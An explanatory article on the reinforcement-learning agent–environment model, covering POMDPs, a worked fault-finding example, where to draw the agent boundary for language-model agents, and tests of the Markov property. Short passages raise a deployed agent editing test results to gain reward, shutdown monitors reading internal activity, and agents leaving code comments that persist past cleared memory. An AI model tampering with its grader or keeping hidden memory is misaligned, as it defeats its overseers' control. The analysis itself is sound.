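# The agent–environment model in reinforcement learning: its assumptions and where they strain for advanced AI agents

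## The agent–environment model and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that learn what to do from a numerical score. Almost all of its theory starts from the agent–environment model. In this model, the agent makes decisions and sends actions to the environment, which is everything else. The environment returns observations and a number called the reward. The agent's goal is to maximise the total reward.

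The model grew out of work on control and industrial planning in the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers now use it to describe language models that browse websites and write code, and people often use it to reason about how very capable AI systems will behave. It works well for many purposes, but it rests on a number of assumptions. Most go unstated because they hold automatically in a board game or a factory simulation.

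### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and environment interact in steps. At step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, and a reward $r_t$ follows. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat steps and actions broadly in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook (2018). A step need not last a fixed time, and an action can be a voltage applied to a motor or a decision about whether to go to graduate school.

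The history, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy $\pi$ maps the history, or some summary of it, to an action or to probabilities over actions. This notation applies to current systems with little change. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe a language-model agent's task, with online shopping as the example. The observation is the current web page together with the instruction, the action is text that stands for a search or a click, and the environment returns the next page and a reward.

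The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and gives earlier rewards more weight. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) also interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues after each step. Under this interpretation, the discounted sum equals the total reward the agent would collect on average before the run ends. If every episode ends regardless of discounting, $\gamma$ can be 1, and the return is the undiscounted sum of rewards.

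Chance enters the environment's responses and often the policy as well, so the same policy can produce many different returns. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, noted that once outcomes are random it makes no sense in general to speak of maximising the return, and that we "must agree" to measure a policy by some average. The usual agreement is the expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big],$$

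and an optimal policy is one that makes $J$ as large as possible. That all goals can be well thought of in this form is a further claim, Sutton's reward hypothesis, and the definitions do not depend on it.

### When the agent can see the state

A history grows with every step, so giving the agent a separate instruction for each possible history soon becomes unmanageable. Bellman instead looked for a state, a set of quantities that describes the present situation well enough to choose an action. The agent then needs only a rule for choosing the next action based on the current state.

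A Markov decision process, or MDP, makes this exact. It is a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$:

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions;
- $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s, a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$.

The model assumes that the agent sees the state. Markov decision processes are named for the Markov property, which means that once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Sutton and Barto advise reading this as a restriction on the state, not on the world. If earlier history does help, the state is missing relevant information.

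The best achievable expected return from each state, $V(s)$, then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the average value of the states that action can lead to. An agent that knows $V$ can act optimally over the long run by looking one step ahead.

Bellman (1957) studied equations of this family in *A Markovian Decision Process*, motivated by a fault-finding problem. A machine produces items and has several possible sources of failure, some of them hidden. At each stage, someone must decide whether to inspect a source, replace a part without inspecting it, or continue until a defective item appears. Bellman defined the state as the number of items produced since each source was last inspected, which is known even when the failures are hidden.

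### When the agent cannot see the state

Often no such count exists. A robot in an office building may reach a junction that looks like a dozen others. If it chose its actions from its latest view alone, it would do the same thing at all of them, so it has to remember something from earlier.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the agent knows only through observations. Kaelbling and colleagues define it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$. The first four parts are as before, $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Some authors add the discount factor and the starting probabilities to the tuple. The objective is still the expected return.

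What the agent remembers is a belief state $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden states. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\, \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum in the numerator is the probability of reaching each new state, given the old belief and the action. The factor in front of it raises the probability of states that made the observation likely, relative to the others. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

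The agent can discard the history and choose its actions from the belief $b$ alone. After history $h$, the expected return of any plan is a sum over the possible present states $s$ of the probability of $s$ given $h$ times the plan's average return starting from $s$. By the Markov property, the second factor does not depend on $h$. The history therefore matters only through the probabilities of the states, which make up $b$. If two histories lead to the same belief, the same action is best after both. Statisticians call a summary like $b$ a sufficient statistic.

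All of this holds if $T$, $O$ and the starting belief are right. Kaelbling and colleagues treat the belief itself as the state of a new, fully observable MDP, in which the reward for an action is $\sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$. They concede that this looks strange, since the agent seems to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They reply that the beliefs come from a correct model, so $b(s)$ is the true probability of $s$ and the sum is the true expected reward. If the model is incorrect, this reply fails, and the agent can calculate a high expected reward from unfounded beliefs.

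The POMDP was developed over some thirty years. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) addresses control when the controller knows the state only in part. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) derives the form of the solution when a finite number of decisions remain, and illustrates it with machine maintenance. The 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues presented this operations-research work to AI researchers and added a new algorithm for finding exact solutions. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) still calls the POMDP the standard model of an agent acting under partial observability.

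### A worked example: finding a software fault

A program has one fault, which is equally likely to be in module A or module B. The agent is a debugging system that can run a test to locate the fault, repair A, or repair B. Each test gives a reward of −1, and its result is correct 80% of the time, with independent errors across runs. Either repair ends the episode, with a reward of 10 if it is correct and −20 if it is wrong. Rewards are not discounted.

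The example resembles the tiger problem in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper, where an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them and can listen, for a negative reward, before it opens either. In POMDP terms, the hidden state is either the location of the fault or a final "finished" state in which nothing more happens and all rewards are zero. Testing does not change the state. The formalism does not distinguish actions that gather information from actions that change the world, so test and repair are two actions in $A$ with different effects.

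Start with the beliefs. Suppose the first test names A. The probability that the fault is in A becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

If the second test also names A, it becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{16}{17} \approx 0.94.$$

If the second test names B instead, the two reports cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. So the belief depends only on the difference between the number of reports naming A and the number naming B. The history A, B, A leaves the agent in the same position as a single A, except that it has spent 2 more on tests, which it cannot recover.

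Now the repairs. If the module in the lead is the faulty one with probability $b$, repairing it at once is worth

$$10b - 20(1-b) = 30b - 20.$$

A repair's average payoff is −5 at a belief of 0.5, 4 at a belief of 0.8, and about 8.24 after two agreeing reports. A repair loses money on average when the belief is below two thirds.

Consider the plan "test until one module leads by two reports, then repair it". Write $V_0$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the expected return from here on when the modules are level, when one leads by one, and when one leads by two. From level, any report gives somebody a lead of one. From a lead of one, the next report agrees with the leader with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and otherwise brings things back to level. So:

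$$V_2 = 30 \times \tfrac{16}{17} - 20 \approx 8.24$$
$$V_1 = -1 + 0.68\,V_2 + 0.32\,V_0 = 4.6 + 0.32\,V_0$$
$$V_0 = -1 + V_1$$

Putting the second line into the third gives $0.68\,V_0 = 3.6$, so $V_0 \approx 5.29$ and $V_1 \approx 6.29$.

Comparing the alternatives at each point shows that no other plan does better. When the modules are level, repairing is worth −5 and testing 5.29. At a lead of one, repairing is worth 4 and testing 6.29. At a lead of two, repairing is worth 8.24. Another test would give a reward of −1 and lead either to a lead of three, with probability 0.765 and a repair worth 9.54, or back to a lead of one, worth 6.29. Testing is therefore worth about 7.78, so the agent should stop and repair. Beyond a lead of two, the next report cannot change which module the agent would repair, so another test would only reduce its expected return by 1.

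The same method gives the worth of stricter and looser rules:

| Lead required before repair | Chance that the repair is right | Average number of tests | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 0.500 | 0 | −5.00 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.94 | 5.29 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.85 | 4.69 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 6.61 | 3.27 |

An agent that knew the location without testing would collect 10. The best plan has an expected return 4.71 lower. Tests account for 2.94 of the difference, and the one repair in seventeen that turns out wrong accounts for the remaining 1.76 or so. Reacting to the reports also raises the return. An agent that had to fix the number of tests in advance would do best with three tests and a majority vote, for an expected return of 3.88 instead of 5.29.

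This example illustrates Smallwood and Sondik's result about the shape of the solution. Let $p$ be the probability that the fault is in A. Repairing A is worth $30p - 20$ and repairing B is worth $10 - 30p$, so each plots as a straight line against $p$. Any longer plan also gives a straight line, because its worth is an average of what it earns if the fault is in A and what it earns if the fault is in B, weighted by the probability of each. The agent follows whichever line is highest at its current belief. The upper edge of these lines sags in the middle, where the agent is unsure where the fault is and expects to earn less, and the depth of the sag shows how much a test could be worth.

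How far ahead a module should be depends on values such as the reliability of its observations and the size of the penalty. The tiger problem, with 85% reliable listening and a penalty of 100, also requires a lead of two. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the reliability to 65%, the required lead rose to five.

### What the calculation took for granted

The figure of 5.29 is exact, given the set-up. The set-up contains at least eight premises.

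- There is a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. The debugging system is one thing and the faulty program is another, and nothing that happens in the program can alter the system's memory or its policy.
- The channels are fixed. The agent has three actions and receives one of two reports. It cannot read the source code, ask a colleague, or find a fourth thing to do.
- The hidden state is Markov. The location of the fault is all that matters, and each test errs independently given that location. If the test tool merely repeated a stored result, the second "A" would carry no news and the belief should have stayed at 0.8.
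- The agent knows the model or can learn it. The calculation used the numbers 0.5 and 0.8 as facts. If the test is really right only 60% of the time, a repair after one report is worth −2, while the agent computes 4. Latha and colleagues call full knowledge of the transition probabilities a strong assumption where people estimate them from data, and they study "robust" models that allow a whole set of probabilities instead. An agent that has to learn the model needs the truth to be somewhere among its hypotheses, which is why Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent, starts from a prior over all computable environments.
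- The environment waits while the agent thinks. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the interaction as synchronous. The fault does not spread during the Bayes update, and the update costs nothing.
- The agent maximises expected value. Latha and colleagues point out that two strategies with the same expected reward can carry very different risks. A company that could not survive a wrong repair might well prefer a required lead of three, which cuts the chance of one from 1 in 17 to 1 in 65 and gives up only 0.60 of expected return. By the expected-return standard that choice is a mistake.
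- Reward is a single number, and rewards add. One wrong repair is exactly as bad as twenty tests, and no outcome is so bad that a sufficient number of small gains could not make up for it.
- The reward function is fixed and out of reach. The 10 arrives if and only if the repair is correct, and none of the three actions touches the process that decides this. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent by definition, on the ground that it defines the task.

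Nobody in the field thinks that all of these assumptions hold everywhere. Sutton and Barto observe that an exact solution relies on known dynamics, enough computing power and the Markov property, and that the three are "rarely true in practice". Backgammon has known dynamics and the Markov property, but it also has about $10^{20}$ positions, so an exact solution would take thousands of years on the computers they had in mind. Practitioners approximate instead, and the approximation is often good. Whether a false assumption causes problems depends on what the model is used for.

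### Stating a task, training a system, predicting its behaviour

The most modest use of the model is to state a task. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into an environment, which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, and a task, which adds a reward function, a starting distribution, a discount factor and a horizon. One environment can have any number of tasks. Used this way, the fault-finding example is a scoring rule. A human engineer, a ten-line script and a language model can all attempt the task, and we can compare each one's average score with the maximum of 5.29. The scores don't show how any of them works. Liu and colleagues use the model in a similar way to estimate a new agent's expected return from recorded runs of other agents, without first running the new agent on real websites.

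A training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return over many sampled episodes, and its success depends partly on whether the model's premises hold. Luo and colleagues note that many modern environments violate one of these premises, the Markov property, especially environments that involve language, memory or tool use. The violation hardly matters for scoring, since anyone can add up the rewards in a log. But a learning method that treats the latest report as the state must give the histories (A, A) and (B, A) the same value and the same action, because both end in "A". The first history calls for a repair worth 8.24, while the second leaves the modules level and is worth 5.29 with further testing.

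The third use is to predict that a trained system will choose whatever maximises its expected return. This is an empirical claim about the system that is not part of the definition of a POMDP. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has a standard mathematical model of environments but none of agents. Most of the theory treats the agent only as the means of producing a solution. Someone who uses the POMDP to describe a real AI system is therefore relying on the agent half of the model, which the theory barely specifies. Sutton and Barto give a practical reason for caution. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, played with exceptional skill but may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions, namely those that never come up against expert players.

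In the fault-finding example, an observer could have good evidence and still predict a system's behavior wrongly. A system might learn to repair a module as soon as two reports in a row name it. After the reports A, B, B, it would repair B at a belief of 0.8, where the optimal agent would test again. But the two act identically in about 81% of episodes, and the simpler rule has an expected return of 4.86, compared with 5.29 for the optimal one. An observer with a modest number of logs could easily conclude that the system tracks probabilities and weighs them against the penalties for mistakes. The observer would then expect it to become more careful if the penalty for a wrong repair rose to 200, but it would behave as before because it only looks for two matching reports.

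The same premise can thus be safe to rely on in one use and false in another. The last premise on the list is that the agent cannot tamper with its reward. An engineer who scores finished logs on a separate machine can rely on this completely. In training, it holds if the program that computes the reward runs where the agent's actions cannot affect it, which someone can check. For a deployed debugging agent with permission to edit the test results and the record of what counts as fixed, the premise may be false, and then 5.29 is no longer the most reward the agent can collect.

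## Deciding what counts as the agent and what as its environment

In the fault-finding example, the boundary between the agent and the faulty program was given. A real debugging system consists of a neural network, several programs, some files and perhaps a second copy of itself, and whoever models it has to decide which of these make up the agent.

### The textbook convention

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, as a general rule. This makes the agent smaller than the robot or animal that houses it. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment, because the agent can choose a voltage but cannot dictate how far the arm moves. An animal's muscles and skeleton also belong to the environment, as does the computation of reward, even if it happens inside the body. The boundary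 doesn't depend on what the agent knows. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still find its task difficult, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

A modeller can draw the boundary between agent and environment in several places for the same machine. Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions begin at the pedals and steering wheel, at the torque of the tyres, at the muscles, or at the choice of destination. Choosing the actions, states and rewards settles the boundary. Sutton and Barto leave it as an exercise to decide whether there is a more fundamental reason to prefer one choice. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift over time, as the agent's control and understanding grow.

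### Sorting the parts of a language-model agent

A language-model agent consists of a model, which produces text in small units called tokens, and a harness, which is everything else. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; rules for what enters and leaves the context window (the text the model can see); and controls such as limits and checks. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that the model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed during use. The model can still produce different outputs from the same context because the system draws tokens at random.

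Recent work places the boundary between agent and environment differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns reasoning to the model and memory to the harness. *Planarian* (2026) counts files, running processes and network services as the state of the environment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the agent's intelligence as spread across weights, memory stores, skills and tools, which leaves little outside the agent.

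A deployed model usually cannot change its weights, so Sutton and Barto's rule, taken literally, would place them in the environment and leave no agent. The rule makes sense only for things the decision maker acts on, and the weights are the decision maker. Sutton and Barto define the agent as the learner and decision maker together, so during training it also includes the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

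There are two natural places to draw the boundary between agent and environment, depending on whether an action is the next token or a complete tool call.

| Part | Boundary around the model | Boundary around model and harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Agent | Agent |
| Sampling code | Agent if the action is the token drawn; environment if the action is the list of probabilities | Agent |
| Context window | Environment, which presents it as the observation | Agent, as working memory |
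| Memory files | Environment | Agent if nothing else can write to them, otherwise environment |
| Tools | Environment | Environment |
| Copies working in parallel | Environment | Environment, unless the whole team is the agent |
| Grader | Environment | Environment |

The context window moves from the agent to the environment because the model can add text to it but cannot delete the user's instructions or stop the harness from trimming old messages. Other copies of the model remain part of the environment because one copy cannot choose another's actions, even if their weights are identical. *Beyond the Model* (2026) describes harnesses that delegate parts of a task to subagents, which adds communication overhead. A modeller can treat such a team as one agent with a joint action, but this leaves out the overhead unless the modeller adds it separately. The grader also remains part of the environment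 even when the agent can reach it, although that access violates a different assumption.

Which column to use depends on the question. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes SWE-agent, a coding system whose developers designed special commands for browsing, editing and testing code. It solved 12.5% of the tasks in a standard benchmark at the first attempt. The score is old, but the developers' argument that the interface materially shaped the system's behaviour still matters. Such a score measures the model and harness together, so anyone using scores to compare two models has to keep the harness the same.

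### Moving a memory file across the boundary

Suppose the harness clears the debugging agent's context after every round of testing. The agent keeps a tally in a file, which reads "level", "A ahead by one" or "B ahead by one". In each round it reads the tally and runs a test. If a module now leads by two, the agent repairs that module. Otherwise it saves the new tally.

If the file counts as part of the agent, the original calculation still holds. There are three actions and two possible observations, and the tally is part of the agent's internal state. The agent remembers by updating that state between an observation and the next action, and the update never appears in the history.

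If the file is outside the agent, there are seven actions, because the agent can also read the file or write any of the three tallies. The observations include the three tallies and a confirmation after each write, as well as the two test reports. The hidden state has to include the contents of the file as well as the location of the fault. To remember a tally, the agent has to write it to the file and read it later. A round of testing therefore takes three steps instead of one, so a modeller who discounts rewards at each step would have to adjust $\gamma$.

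If reading and writing carry no penalty and there is no discounting, the expected return is 5.29 under both descriptions, because the system behaves identically. Without the file, the agent's best policy is to repair after a single report, for an expected return of 3.00. The file adds 2.29, and the choice of boundary determines whether that gain counts as the agent's own ability or as help from its environment.

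### Agents and environments are formally symmetric

The mathematics does not mark either side as the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, start from an interface, a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a finite set of observations $\mathcal{O}$ with at least two members each. An agent $\lambda$ maps histories that end in an observation to probabilities over actions. An environment $e$ maps histories that end in an action to probabilities over observations:

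$$\lambda: \mathcal{H}_{\dots\mathcal{O}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}), \qquad e: \mathcal{H}_{\dots\mathcal{A}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O}).$$

Swapping the action set $\mathcal{A}$ and the observation set $\mathcal{O}$ turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. For example, the faulty program and its test tool become an agent whose observations are "test" and "repair" and whose actions are reports.

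The symmetry also holds for measures of influence. Empowerment is how much a system can influence what it later observes, and plasticity is how much its observations can influence it. Abel, Bowling and colleagues prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. But if both are above zero for the agent, they are also above zero for its environment, so the environment would count as an agent too.

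The asymmetry comes from what modellers add, mainly a reward for the agent alone. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) objects that in the usual model the agent learns while the environment only reveals what it already was, which excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. This objection is too strong for the definition above, because $e$ can depend on the whole history and so can describe another system that learns. The paper also objects that the model takes the boundary as given and omits the processes that form it, and this objection still applies.

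### Does the boundary depend on the observer?

Earlier the same year, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argued that any measurement of a system's agency, meaning its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, is relative to a reference frame. The paper takes four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology, and argues that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of them.

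- The system has a boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which can count as part of the person or not. Anna Harutyunyan's essay *What Is an Agent?* (2020) makes the same point, that an observer can plausibly draw the boundary with the stick on either side.
- The system is the source of its own actions. A causal model can support or refute this depending on which variables the modeller puts in.
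- The system has a goal. Every behaviour is consistent with a reward function that is zero everywhere, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20° can be described as aiming for 20°. Calling a goal meaningful takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
- The system adapts. A policy that assigns one fixed action to each input responds to its inputs, but the assignment never changes. The observer has to decide which kind of change counts.

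Abel, Barreto and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They also say they have no formal definition of a frame, no formal proof of their main claim and no settled rule for choosing among frames.

The argument shows that someone has to choose, but less convincingly that the choice is arbitrary. Two people who disagree about the stick may just be describing two different systems. The paper anticipates this reply and rests its claim on the other three conditions as well. But with adaptation, one word covers two properties, and the disagreement ends once each observer says which one they mean. Goals are harder, because observers with the same data can still disagree about what a system's goal is. Experiments narrow the disagreement. If someone turns the dial to 25°, a working thermostat follows the new setting and a broken one does not. The paper itself limits the problem of inferring rewards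 from behaviour to cases without intervention.

Where to draw the boundary depends on the purpose, but a boundary can still be wrong for a given purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a deployed agent could delete a customer's database has to include the harness, because the harness grants the permissions. Drawing the boundary around the weights alone would give the wrong answer, even if it works well for comparing two models. Abel, Barreto and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible basis for choosing a frame, and it seems a good one for engineering questions.

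Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, works out which quantities change with the boundary. The paper starts with a game-playing system that shrinks each screen image before a neural network processes it. The shrinking can count as part of the agent or of the environment, and the optimal value function generally differs depending on the choice. The optimal policy, its expected return and the Bellman error, which measures how far a value estimate is from satisfying Bellman's equation, can also differ. The expected return of a fixed policy from the start of the task does not change. One can estimate it by averaging the returns from many runs, without specifying the boundary.

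Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A learner that cannot tell them apart predicts 0.5 for both. If the agent–environment boundary keeps the two situations distinct, both predictions are wrong and the standard theory guarantees a return of only −0.5. If the boundary merges them, the prediction is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5. The learner, the data and the actual average return of 0.5 are the same either way.

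The same thing happens in the fault-finding example. If the boundary moves so that the agent sees where the fault is, the optimal return rises from 5.29 to 10. The old rule of waiting for a lead of two gets the same return as before, but it is no longer optimal. Jiang calls the extreme version "boundary 0", where the state includes every random draw in advance, so an optimal agent knows how all of them will turn out.

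This matters when one system learns by copying another. An expert that sees the fault's location never runs a test, so a learner that copies the expert without seeing the location can only repair a module at random, for an expected return of −5. Jiang proves that demonstrations from an optimal policy can be completely useless to a learner that sees less. The choice of boundary doesn't change a given policy's return, but it sets the standard for calling the policy optimal, and a badly chosen standard can mislead both an evaluator and a learner.

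### Memory in the surroundings

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent can gain from memory outside it. The paper defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier. For example, if a reader always sees a page unfolded before seeing its corner folded, the folded corner is an artifact of the unfolded page.

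Their main theorem is about a history $H$ that contains an artifact. It says that a shorter sequence $H'$, with one observation fewer, carries just as much information about the next observation:

$$\mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H) = \mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H').$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. The proof deletes the earlier observation and keeps the artifact. This loses no information, because the artifact determines the deleted observation.

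On one definition, an agent externalises memory if no agent of the same design and equal or smaller capacity could match its performance without the artifacts. The experiments test a related condition, that a smaller agent with artifacts does at least as well as a larger one without them.

The agents search for a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each marked with a faint pattern of visual noise. They see the cells around them and receive a reward of 1 each time they reach the goal, then start again. The simplest agents score each action by a weighted sum of pixels. The table gives their average total reward over 30 runs.

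| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

A simple agent with 16 weights earns more than three times as much reward when the shortest path is visible as one with 64 weights earns without it. Martin and colleagues also tried a longer path, a misleading path, a random path and a set of landmarks. Each met the condition for at least one size of these simple agents. Some neural networks also met it, but none did with the misleading path.

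The shortest path had the largest effect, but it is the weakest evidence about memory because the experimenters drew it, so an agent could follow it without ever having been there. Only the fading trail records the agent's own past, and it met the condition for just one size of agent, 256 weights. Even that result depends on a comparison with agents that had 400 weights and no path, which happened to score lower than those with 256 weights and no path. The number of weights also determined how much of the image these agents could see, so the experiments varied memory and visual input together.

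The trail result is still relevant to real systems, because nothing in the reward encouraged the agents to leave or follow a trail. A debugging agent could similarly leave comments in the code that guide its next session. An engineer who clears its context and memory file would then be wrong to assume that it starts afresh.

### Checking for undeclared paths

A boundary works for a calculation if the agent and environment affect each other only through the channels the model declares. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* lists these channels by adding internal states to the POMDP. The environment's state produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state produces an action, and the action changes the environment. Reward is another declared channel from the environment to the agent.

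Checking a boundary means recording, for each part of the system, everything that can read, change, stop or duplicate it. Any causal path between the agent and its environment that is not on the declared list breaches the model. Four such breaches are common in language-model agents.

- Edited weights: developers may train the model further on records of its sessions, or the agent may have access to the file that holds its weights. Its actions then change its later policy, while the model assumes that actions change only the environment.
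- Shared memory: suppose a second copy of the debugging agent, working on another program, saves its tallies to the same file. If it overwrites 10% of the first agent's saved tallies with "A ahead" or "B ahead" at random, the first agent's expected return falls from 5.29 to 4.82. At 50% it falls to 2.85, which is less than the 3.00 the agent could earn with no file at all.
- Shutdown: the discount factor can already represent a constant chance that the run stops after each step. It cannot represent a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and stops the run when something looks suspicious, because then the internal state affects the outcome without any action.
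- Copying: if an operator duplicates a run halfway through, one history has two continuations. The modeller has to say whose rewards count, and each copy's actions may now affect the other.

An engineer will find many of these paths by checking file permissions, network settings and process logs. Replays can reveal others. In a replay, the engineer gives the agent the same history under two different conditions, such as with and without a second copy running, and compares how often it picks each action. Each condition needs many runs because the model draws tokens at random. If the frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, something outside the recorded history is affecting the policy. A replay can only find paths that are active during the test.

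The list will never be complete for a physical system. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment, but no real computer is separated in this way. The modeller has to judge which paths could change the answer to the question being studied, and then close each one, add it to the model or move the boundary. In the shared-file case, giving each copy its own file restores the 5.29. If that is impossible, the modeller can put the file in the environment and include the overwriting in the transition probabilities. An agent that plans with this model can allow for unreliable tallies, and at worst it can ignore the file and collect 3.00.

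## Choosing a state and testing whether it carries enough of the past

After drawing the boundary, the modeller has to decide which facts make up the state. The standard theory requires the state to have the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. Whether a debugging session has this property can depend on which facts the modeller includes in the state.

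Suppose an engineer runs the test from the fault-finding example repeatedly and takes the latest report as the state. If the latest report names A, the next one will also name A 68% of the time. That figure rises to 76% if the report before the latest also named A, and falls to 50% if it named B. The earlier report still helps predict the next one, so the latest report is not a Markov state. The lead of one module over the other is a Markov state, because the belief depends only on that lead.

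The full history always works as a state because it leaves out nothing from the past. But no state ever recurs, since every history is longer than the one before it. After 20 tests there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of reports but only 21 possible leads. An algorithm that learns the value of a state by averaging what followed it has to visit the state many times, and it would hardly ever see the same long history twice. Neural networks reduce this problem by treating similar histories alike, but they then have to learn which differences matter.

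### Does the past still help?

You can test a proposed state by checking whether, with the state and action held fixed, earlier events still improve the prediction of the next observation or reward. If they do, the state is missing relevant information.

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly observations violate the Markov property. One statistical model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A second model predicts the first model's errors, once from the current step alone and once with the two previous steps added. The score is the fraction of the second model's error that the extra history removes.

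Mysore tested the score on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The score was 0 when the agent could see the positions and velocities of the cart and pole, and rose to 0.42 when Mysore hid the velocities. Without the velocities, a policy that saw only the current positions earned an average reward of 43, while one that also saw the two previous observations earned the maximum of 500. This makes sense because successive positions show how fast something is moving.

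The score is much less reliable as a general detector. Mysore also added noise that carries over from one step to the next, in 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm. Stronger carry-over is a worse violation, so it should have raised the score. The score rose in 7 combinations but fell in 8, because the first statistical model had learned the noise pattern and left nothing for the second to detect. The score also depends on the policy used to collect the data. With the velocities hidden, it was 0.42 for a trained policy and 0.002 for one that acted at random. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a state is good enough.

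*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a formal hypothesis test for whether a state carries enough of the past. The test uses the present step to predict both the next state and the previous step. If the present state carries everything relevant, the errors in the forward and backward predictions are unrelated. A correlation between them shows that the past influences the future in some way that the present state doesn't capture.

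Shi and colleagues use the test to decide how much history to keep. They start with one time step as the state and, if the test rejects the Markov property, add steps one at a time until it no longer does. They applied this to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hourly record held average blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise intensity, and the action was the insulin dose. The test rejected the Markov property for windows of one, two and three hours but not four. Policies learned with a four-hour window also had the best estimated return on patients left out of the training data, at −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour and −59.6 for ten. Longer windows can do worse because they give the learner more irrelevant detail to fit.

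The choice of four hours depends on the significance threshold. Shi and colleagues set it at 0.01, so four hours passed with a p-value of 0.068. With a threshold of 0.1, the procedure would have gone on to five.

In a POMDP no fixed window is enough, because an observation that drops out of the window may still carry information about the hidden state. Shi and colleagues checked this on a version of the tiger problem in which listening is right 70% of the time. Their test usually rejected the Markov property for windows of up to ten steps, though it lost power as the window grew. When they added the tiger's true location to the state, rejections fell to about the rate expected by chance. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends the same sequence of tests to determine whether a fixed window is enough. If some window passes, the modeller can merge its steps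 into a new state and use ordinary methods; otherwise, the modeller needs methods built for POMDPs.

A state can also fail the test for reasons that don't matter. If each report carries a timestamp, earlier timestamps may help predict the next one, but that doesn't help the agent choose which module to repair. Before enlarging the state, it is worth checking whether the extra history improves reward prediction or the return of a policy that uses it.

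### A test tool that repeats itself

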